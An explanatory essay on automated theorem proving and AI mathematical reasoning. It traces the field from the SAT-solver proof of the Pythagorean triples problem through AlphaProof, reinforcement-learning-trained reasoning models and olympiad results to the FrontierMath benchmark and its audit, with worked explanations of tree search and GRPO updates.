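A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

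There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, so no computer could try them one at a time. Heule and his colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a set of clauses. They gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group. The triple 3, 4, 5 yields two clauses, one requiring at least one of its variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false. If the solver has put 3 and 4 in the first group, it must put 5 in the second, which may determine where other numbers go. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause ruling out the combination that caused it, and so avoids a vast number of other divisions containing that combination.

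Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million parts and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, a total of 35,000 processor hours. They had first estimated 300,000 hours, but reduced this by manually adjusting the formula that chose where to split. People therefore contributed knowledge of how to search, as well as translating the problem into clauses.

The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check that regenerated the proof and used 2,608 days of processor time to verify it with a formally verified program. The check assumes that the clauses correctly express the original problem.

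A person can follow the last step of the argument. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 cannot go in either group. The enormous computation is needed to show that every successful division places those four numbers this way, and nobody knows a shorter proof. Heule and his colleagues say that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

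### What sceptics could say in 2016

Dean and Naibo argue that the Robbins and Pythagorean results came from brute-force search, and that both problems had a form that suited it. In each case, a "yes" answer means that there is a finite object that a computer can recognise. For the Robbins conjecture, this object is a derivation from three equations, and for the triples it is a number n such that every division of 1 to n fails. A program that tried larger and larger values of n would eventually have reached 7,825. Goldbach's conjecture is different, because testing more and more even numbers could refute it but never prove it.

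This explains why searching could work on those two problems. In principle, a program could also search for a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture, because such a proof, if one exists, is a finite object that a computer can recognise. But it would probably be much longer than EQP's proof, and nobody knew how to guide a search that far.

By 2016, machines had settled finite case checks and short algebraic problems that people had prepared for them. People had reduced the four-colour theorem to a list of configurations, found the condition that EQP had to establish, and tuned the search for the Pythagorean triples problem. Applying any of these programs to a different field would have taken a great deal of new human work. EQP had found a proof that had defeated good mathematicians, so it was no longer reasonable to claim that a computer could never do so. In 1992 Art Quaife, a developer of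 theorem-proving software, had predicted that the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture would one day be "fair game" for such programs, but in 2016 there was still no known way to get from eight-day searches in algebra to problems like those.

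## 2000 to 2024: The modern argument and proof search guided by learning

EQP found its proof in eight days partly because McCune had restricted its search. If a program could learn this kind of guidance, people would no longer have to supply it for each new problem. The modern argument that machines will surpass mathematicians depends heavily on this possibility, though the best-known early version of the prediction did not.

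Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, made that prediction in *Rough structure and classification* (2000), in a section titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?" He expected computers to be better than people at proving theorems by the end of the century, and to be useful assistants before then. He illustrated their use as assistants with an imaginary conversation. A mathematician asks whether, for large N, any set containing a fixed fraction of the numbers from 1 to N must include three evenly spaced members a, a + d and a + 2d. The computer answers yes, because d can be 0. The mathematician rules that out, and they start looking for a real proof.

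Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist at Google, named a much earlier date. In a July 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", or by about 2029. He thought the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. In the published version, Szegedy (2020) made a milder prediction, that automated systems would "rival" humans "in the coming years". *Agda and machine learning* (mechvel, 2020) reproduces the passage.

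Szegedy also wrote of a "human level" reasoning engine, but Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* objects that there may be no single human level. In his draft, Szegedy does suggest judging an AI by whether it can learn to reason as well as the best people in most established fields of mathematics, a standard that no individual mathematician meets.

### The argument and its weakest premise

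Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A computer can check any proof written in a formal language.
2. The checker can therefore mark an unlimited number of practice attempts.
3. From this practice a neural network can learn which steps to try, as networks did in the board game Go.
4. Machines can translate existing mathematics into formal language, which gives the network problems to practise on and theorems to use.
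5. Computing power keeps growing, so the network can practise more and search further.
6. Machines will therefore become better than mathematicians at proving theorems.

All five premises are in Szegedy's paper. Gowers could not have appealed to Go in 2000, when Go programs were still weak, and he has generally favoured a different approach. In the abstract of a later talk, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, he separates a "machine-oriented" approach, which exploits the speed and memory of computers, from a "human-oriented" one, which imitates how people find proofs. He argues that only the second will get the field past its impasse. Azerbayev (2022) replied in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* with an analogy to linguistics. Linguists know a great deal about grammar, but attempts to build language software from that knowledge failed, and the systems that work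 learned from data. He expected the same to happen in theorem proving.

The premise about checking was already secure, since by 2019 people had written formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra. Premise 5, that computing power would grow, was also fairly safe. Szegedy cited a Google machine that could do more than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second for machine learning. But faster computers do little to help an unguided search, because of the combinatorial explosion, so premise 5 adds little to the argument unless premise 3 is true.

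Szegedy's main evidence for premise 3 was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself and became stronger than any human at all three. He acknowledged that mathematics is harder. A Go program can always practise against an equally strong copy of itself, but a theorem prover has no opponent to keep the difficulty matched to its ability. Each step in a proof can use any known theorem or introduce any expression, whereas Go has at most 361 moves to choose from. The result of a game indicates which side played better, but a failed proof attempt reveals little about which of its steps were good. Mathematics also has many loosely connected fields, so it requires a wider range of skills than Go. Researchers had already trained networks to guide theorem provers, and one system, DeepHOL-Zero, had learned without any human proofs to copy. Most of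 the proofs these systems found were short.

The second premise has a gap, because a checker that verifies answers still needs a source of worthwhile problems. A program could generate endless true statements, but almost all of them would be pointless. Szegedy knew of no way to steer a search automatically towards interesting ones, so he concluded that the safest source of problems was the whole of human mathematics. Nearly all of it is written in ordinary language, and formalising the Kepler conjecture alone had taken more than 20 person-years, so he needed machines to do the formalising.

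That made translation the weakest premise in 2020, since almost nothing supported it. According to Szegedy, no early attempt had been even partially useful. He listed four ways in which a system that taught itself to translate could fail. Its first translations might be too poor to learn from, or it might train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. It might also fill up with incorrect statements that it could never prove, or master one field and never manage another. Training on mistranslations is the most awkward of these problems, because a wrong translation can be easy to prove. For example, the prover would succeed at once with the faulty definition that made every number even, and this success would look like a reason to keep the translation.

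To avoid exact translation, Szegedy proposed that a network look at an image of a page and predict a list of numbers representing the meaning of the statement on it. A prover would then explore true formal statements until it found one with a similar list. He expected direct translation to be "brittle, hard to engineer and unlikely to work", but this was too pessimistic. Two years later, Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models could directly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly, which they called surprising. The models were still far from translating research papers, but premise 4 now had a working example.

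Even if all five premises are true, they don't imply a date. Gowers and Szegedy predicted similar outcomes but dated them about seventy years apart, because they disagreed about how fast the work would go. The argument is also limited to proving statements that someone has already chosen. Szegedy expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles to posing interesting questions and giving the system high-level direction, so even his forecast left much of theory building to people.

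### How learned proof search works

Take the theorem that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. A program of the AlphaZero type looks for a proof like this:

1. It starts from a state, which is the set of open goals. These are the statements it still has to prove, along with the assumptions it may use for each. At first there is one goal, the theorem itself.
2. A neural network called the policy reads the state s and gives each possible next step a a probability π(a|s). In Lean the steps are tactics. Here the policy might give a high probability to induction, the method of proving a statement for 0 and then showing that whenever it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.
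3. The proof assistant carries out the step. If the step is invalid, it reports an error and the program drops that branch. Induction is valid here and replaces the goal with two new ones: that 0 × 1 is even, and that (n + 1)(n + 2) is even if n(n + 1) is.
4. The network also estimates v(s), the chance of finishing the proof from the new state. Both goals look easy, so the estimate should be high. (The second follows because (n + 1)(n + 2) is n(n + 1) plus 2(n + 1).)
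5. The program repeats this from whichever state looks most promising, building a tree of partial proofs.
6. When a branch has no open goals left, the kernel checks the complete proof. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 otherwise.
7. The program retrains the network on what the search found, then moves on to further problems.

In step 5, AlphaZero decides where to look next by choosing the step a with the highest value of

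Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average estimate of success in the states the search has reached through a. N(s) counts the visits to s, N(s, a) counts how many of them continued with a, and c is a constant. The search tries a step with a high π early on. Each further try shrinks the second term, so the search turns to other steps if that one keeps leading nowhere. *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay on the Substack lemmata, calls the network a "move evaluator". The tree search lets the program look more than one move ahead.

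The aim of training is to find network weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(x, τ)],

where x is a theorem drawn from the training problems, τ is an attempt to prove it by a network with weights θ, and R is the reward. Since R is always 0 or 1, J(θ) is simply the proportion of attempts that succeed. AlphaZero increases it indirectly. For each state s in its searches, it adjusts the weights to reduce

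L(θ) = (z − v(s))² − Σₐ p(a|s) log π(a|s),

apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. Here z is the final outcome, and p(a|s) is the share of the search's visits to s that continued with a. The first part is small when the network predicted the outcome well. The second is small when the network's first guesses match the steps that the search came to prefer after looking ahead. The next search then starts from better guesses.

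An unguided search for a twenty-step proof, with ten options at each step, has 10²⁰ possible sequences to try. If only one of them works and a trained policy gives the right step a probability of 0.5 each time, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.5²⁰, so the program needs about a million attempts. At 0.9 it needs about eight. Estimating whether a partial proof will succeed also helps. If the program could reliably check after ten steps whether they were all right, a policy with probability 0.5 would need about a thousand attempts at each half, or two thousand in total.

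The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the policy has a 0.5 chance of choosing the right step each time, a forty-step proof takes about 10¹² attempts, a million times as many as a twenty-step proof. Learning slows this growth by an amount that depends on how often the policy is right.

Larger steps also help because they shorten proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, an interview with Strogatz. He said that expanding (x + y)² into x² + 2xy + y² takes about 20 lines from the axioms, but in Lean it has to be one step "or the entire thing would grind to a halt".

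If every attempt at a problem fails during training, the reward is always 0 and the program has no successful proof to learn from. A program that succeeds once in a million attempts could train for a very long time before its first reward. It needs a supply of problems only slightly harder than those it can already solve, which someone or something has to provide.

### GPT-f and its successors

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Polu and Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, a language model that proved theorems in the proof assistant Metamath. A language model writes its steps as text, so it can invent the expressions a proof needs. This addressed one difference between mathematics and Go, where a program chooses from a limited set of moves. GPT-f proved more of Metamath's library than any earlier program. Polu and Sutskever particularly credited training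 the model on other text first and repeatedly retraining its estimates of success. All the theorems were already known, so the result counts only towards the least demanding meaning of "overtake".

Polu and colleagues later improved their model by expert iteration, according to *FIMO* (2023). The model attempts many problems, its successful proofs go into its training data, and the retrained model tries again. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used the result of Lean's proof check directly as a reward and combined the trained model with tree search. Their system is openly documented and similar in outline to AlphaProof.

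### AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students with six problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the company's systems had together solved four of that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and writes its proofs in Lean, solved two in algebra and one in number theory.

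To get enough training problems, the developers adapted Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problem statements from ordinary language into Lean. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reports that the problems ranged in difficulty. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and training on the ones it found improved its network's ability to solve harder problems. It worked through millions of problems in the several weeks before the competition.

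This design requires much less of translation than Szegedy had assumed. AlphaProof needed formal versions only of statements, not of human proofs, and the statements used for training didn't have to match the originals. If the translator turns "every prime greater than 2 is odd" into "every prime is odd", the new statement is false, but AlphaProof can disprove it with the counterexample 2, and that disproof is a valid training example. A poor translator could still produce too many trivial problems, but its errors couldn't cause the prover to learn false mathematics.

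During the competition, AlphaProof generated variants of the problems it was trying to solve and kept training on them until it found a full solution. On the Lean forum, Jason Rute shared some examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. A variant might restrict a statement to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

The first problem of the 2024 olympiad shows why this could help. The task is to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Consider the variant in which α must be a whole number. Nothing needs rounding, so the sum is α · n(n + 1)/2. When n is 2, this equals 3α, which is a multiple of 2 only if α is even. Every even α works, because α/2 is then a whole number and the sum is n times (n + 1) · α/2. The even numbers are also the answer to the original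 problem. A full proof must also rule out every α that is not a whole number, but a program that has solved the variant has a candidate answer to prove and has already earned some reward.

The mathematicians Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions. The two systems scored 28 points out of 42, all from perfect solutions, and AlphaProof earned 21 of these. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants had solved. Gowers said that one non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". In 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he called OpenAI's solutions to a set of ten problems extraordinarily impressive, but had reservations about what kind of achievement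 they were.

The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation does little harm in training, but here it would have meant solving the wrong problem. Some of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and according to the announcement, separate informal systems helped determine those answers. The announcement doesn't say how much computing the systems used, which is one of the omissions Tao complains about.

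Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. In one, a snail must cross a board with hidden monsters, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. A student can understand the game from a short description, but a formal version has to define a strategy and what the snail knows after each attempt. Google DeepMind did not say whether this was why the systems failed.

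The journal *Nature* published the full method on 12 November 2025. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. An independent expert consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) pointed to the heavy computation, the days spent on single problems and the restriction to school and undergraduate mathematics. AlphaProof therefore came close to the best students on problems with known answers, given far more time than they had. It was also good evidence for premise 3, because nobody had written rules for which steps it should try in algebra or number theory.

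### What overtook AlphaProof

By the time the *Nature* article appeared, other systems had already done better. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that a version of Gemini that reasons in ordinary language reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. The abstract of the talk *Search, Reason or Recombine?* (Mathematics for and by Large Language Models, 2025) contrasts large-scale search like AlphaProof's with long chains of reasoning in which a model learns to check its own work, and describes a range of methods that combine the two.

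One early combination, Draft, Sketch, and Prove, dates from 2022. A person or a language model writes an informal proof, the system turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover fills each gap. Suppose an outline divides the twenty-step proof in the example above into four gaps of five steps each. If each step has a 0.5 probability of being right, each gap takes about 32 attempts, so the whole proof takes about 128 attempts instead of a million. The hard part is then finding a good outline, and a model can use what people have written about mathematics in ordinary language to do that.

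Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, adds informal reasoning to a similar tree search and produced formal proofs at gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) also compares results on the 2025 Putnam, a twelve-problem competition for North American undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained to use tools such as Lean, solved 11 problems, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

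Translation has improved too. In a test by its developers, the agent system *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, producing about 27,000 lines of Lean. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. The developers supplied the exact statements to prove in a separate file, so the system did not have to decide what the theorems were. Both papers were about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so the test is little evidence of whether the system could handle a very different field, which was one of Szegedy's worries. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list the remaining difficulties in translating mathematics on a large scale, beginning with how to tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original.

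## 2022 to 2026: Language models trained to reason, and their scores

A model that reasons in ordinary language can practise on any problem whose answer a program can check, whereas AlphaProof could practise only on problems written in Lean. Such models were weak at first. In 2021, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, and the company's researchers were elated. By 2023, OpenAI's best model could pass that test easily and had scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a test for American college applicants.

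### How a model learns to reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each, so it can do very little work on a hard question if it has to answer immediately. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve many more word problems when they write out intermediate steps first. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. It can use the earlier results because it reads back its own text as it writes.

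Asking for steps doesn't make the model any better at choosing them, but training with verifiable rewards can. It works like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. An update to the model's weights makes the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.
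4. The process repeats with many other problems.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own, R1, with a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced, called group relative policy optimization. Let o₁, …, o_G be the G solutions the model writes for a question q, and let R₁, …, R_G be their rewards. The method first gives each solution an "advantage":

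Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

In simplified form, it then changes the model's weights θ by

η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ|q).

Here π(oᵢ|q) is the probability that the model writes solution oᵢ, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The mean acts as a baseline, so a solution counts as good only if it did better than the model's average attempt at the same problem. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline, much as AlphaZero estimates v(s).

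If the model writes eight solutions and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58.

To see what this does to a probability, imagine that the model has only two methods for the problem. Method A is right and has probability p = 0.25, and method B is wrong. A single weight z controls the choice, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z starts at about −1.10. A small increase in z raises log p at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.75, and lowers log(1 − p) at a rate of p, or 0.25. The update therefore changes z by

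η · (1/8) · [2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] ≈ 0.43η.

If η is 1, z rises to about −0.67 and the probability of method A rises from 25% to 34%. A real model has billions of weights, and each training step changes them by much less. Since the model uses the same weights for other problems, training can also improve its results on problems that were not in the training data.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes two safeguards in its definition of the complete method. One limits how much a single round of updates can change a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for differing too much from an earlier version of itself.

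If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. AlphaProof has the same difficulty with problems that are too hard, and *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) raises it for language models. A model with a 1% chance of success fails all eight attempts 92% of the time. With 64 attempts, it has a 47% chance of at least one success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often use far more samples per problem with this method than with its predecessors, because the advantage comes entirely from comparing solutions. It also notes that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias. If only one of the eight solutions is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, but if four are correct, each has an advantage of 1.

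A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the model reached it, so a model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasons soundly. Developers can reward individual steps instead, but judging steps is much harder than comparing two numbers. Researchers also dispute whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) calls the second effect "distribution sharpening".

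### Spending more computation on each problem

A trained model can also do better with more computation on a problem, most simply by reasoning for longer. On olympiad-style science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 77% at its highest, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. More reasoning doesn't always help. On the harder research questions in the same test, OpenAI's older model o3 did slightly worse at its high setting than at its medium one, and the company did not explain why.

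Longer reasoning lets a model check its own work. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* read the extremely long reasoning that another OpenAI model, o3-mini, produced in one high-scoring run. The model often caught its own errors and tried something else until it had a solution it treated as reliable.

Another way is to make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, at least one of the 300 succeeds only about 3% of the time, so this works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

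Independence is a strong assumption, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems in a collection every time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is also 1%, but 300 attempts at each problem would still solve only 1% of them. Real models fall between this case and full independence. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes running GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of those had never been solved in another kind of run. In 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. A new tool seems to have helped more than further repetition.

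If a model has a 1% success rate on a problem, 300 attempts will produce about three correct solutions, and someone still has to find them among the 297 wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer fails if the model gives a particular wrong answer more than 1% of the time. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about three correct solutions and fifteen wrong ones, so a solution it accepts has about a one in six chance of being right. If it accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones, the chance is about 90%. Lean's kernel solves this problem for formal proofs, but a model working in ordinary language has to judge its own solutions, and it may repeat the mistake it made while writing them.

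Developers also combine these methods in teams of agents, where some try different approaches and others criticise the results. Google's AI co-mathematician, one such system, reportedly scored 48% on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Tech Jack Solutions points out that a score that takes intensive work by many agents is not comparable with the same score from a single model under standard conditions.

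### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and, unlike AlphaProof, kept to the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

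Both companies solved the same five of the six problems and missed the one that Epoch AI had rated hardest. That problem was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. It is a combinatorics problem, like the two that AlphaProof had failed to solve. Five human contestants solved all six problems.

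In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help and that the organisers graded the solutions. The reported conditions don't cover computing power, so a system could have made thousands of attempts in parallel.

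Some reports count six perfect AI scores, including four obtained by Deedy Das, an investor who gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those four solutions, not the olympiad. These results are weaker evidence, since a language model can overlook a gap in a proof, and in one case Anthropic made both the grader and the model being graded. Even without them, AI had matched the world's best students at the olympiad, though the 42-point maximum makes it impossible to tell from the scores whether AI had surpassed them.

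### FrontierMath

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to last longer than earlier benchmarks. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) recounts its history. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, unpublished problems for it, and when it appeared in November 2024 the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The 300 problems had three levels of difficulty:

- **Tier 1** has problems at the level of the olympiad or a difficult undergraduate course.
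- **Tier 2** has problems for advanced graduate students.
- **Tier 3** has exploratory problems like those a student meets early in a doctorate.

Tao thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest of these for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor did a short research project, typically lasting several weeks, and turned the result into a question that a program could mark. The best AI score at release was about 5%. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

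Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model reason at length and run Python code, up to a limit of a million tokens. The model submits one answer, often a whole number or a formula, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. Some of the later progress therefore came from allowing more computation.

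GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* compared with two other models, raised the record on the original Tier 4 to 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later raised it to 38%.

Meanwhile, the models were revealing errors in the test. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers from five model versions to one Tier 4 problem. OpenAI later found more errors than it expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the test, after correcting or removing 42% of all problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43.

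Scores from before and after the audit are therefore hard to compare. Only 31 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems remained unchanged. If most of the other 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored little more than 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looked. The audit may also have slightly favoured the models, because they could easily flag a problem when their answer differed from the official one but were less likely to detect an error they shared with the problem's author.

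On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Sina reports 90.2% for Fable 5, a difference of one problem. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

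That month Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it could no longer usefully separate the best models. By then AI models had between them solved every problem at least once. Astra was the first to solve the last remaining problem, written by Jay Pantone of Marquette University. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a newer score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, dated 29 September, and attributes it to a test by Epoch AI.

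OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, which is one reason for suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to most of them. In the original Tier 4, it had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems. If its models had trained on those solutions, they should have done better on those 28 problems. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 also scored close to 90%, although Anthropic has no such access to the problems and solutions. Leaked answers therefore don't seem to explain the overall rise, though neither comparison tests Astra.

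### What the scores leave out

A person has already found the answer to every FrontierMath problem, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* points out. Each problem also specifies the type of answer required, such as a whole number. Someone working on an open problem has neither advantage, and may not know whether a slightly different question would be better.

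FrontierMath also marks only the answer. Suppose the problem is to count the ways dominoes can cover a strip 2 squares high and 50 squares long. For strips of length 1 to 5, a program finds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 ways. Anyone who recognises the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, can continue the list to length 50 and get full marks without proving that the pattern holds. When Tier 4 came out, AI had solved three of its problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Olympiad graders mark proofs, but Olympiad problems need no university mathematics.

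The problems are also short by the standards of research. Olympiad contestants have nine hours for six problems, and Epoch AI estimates that a specialist would need several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and days or weeks for the hardest. Nobody has given all of Tier 4 to a group of mathematicians under the same rules, so there is no human score to compare with 97.6%. A single mathematician would probably do far worse than Astra because the problems cover many specialities, but a team large enough to include everyone who wrote the problems could in principle solve them all.

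Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual design for these tests, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours, no longer works. Designers now have to give up at least one of those features, for example by using problems that no human has solved. Astra scored 3% on the 68 open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected for *FrontierMath Erdős*, with a budget of $300 per problem.

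## 2023 to 2026: Tests on which models reason badly

Some researchers have argued that language models only imitate reasoning. In their view, a model matches a question to similar examples in its training data and repeats the steps that worked there. High scores on olympiads and FrontierMath don't rule this out, because even a new problem may resemble old ones. The critics therefore built tests that lengthened a problem or changed one detail to see whether the model still solved it.

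### Multiplication and pattern matching

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models on three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two sit next to each other in the list. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

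Dziri and her colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. A model that had learned long multiplication could have solved the larger problems by repeating the same kinds of steps. The models were more likely to answer a problem correctly when the training data contained the same partial calculations as that problem. Among the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data, 82% had at least one mistake in the working.

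This is good evidence that the models of 2023 often relied on pattern matching. None of them had received the later training with verifiable rewards, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test much longer training.

### Word problems with a detail changed

A year later Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Apple, tried the same idea on school arithmetic. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Google's small Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79%, though GPT-4o stayed at 95%. The team suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

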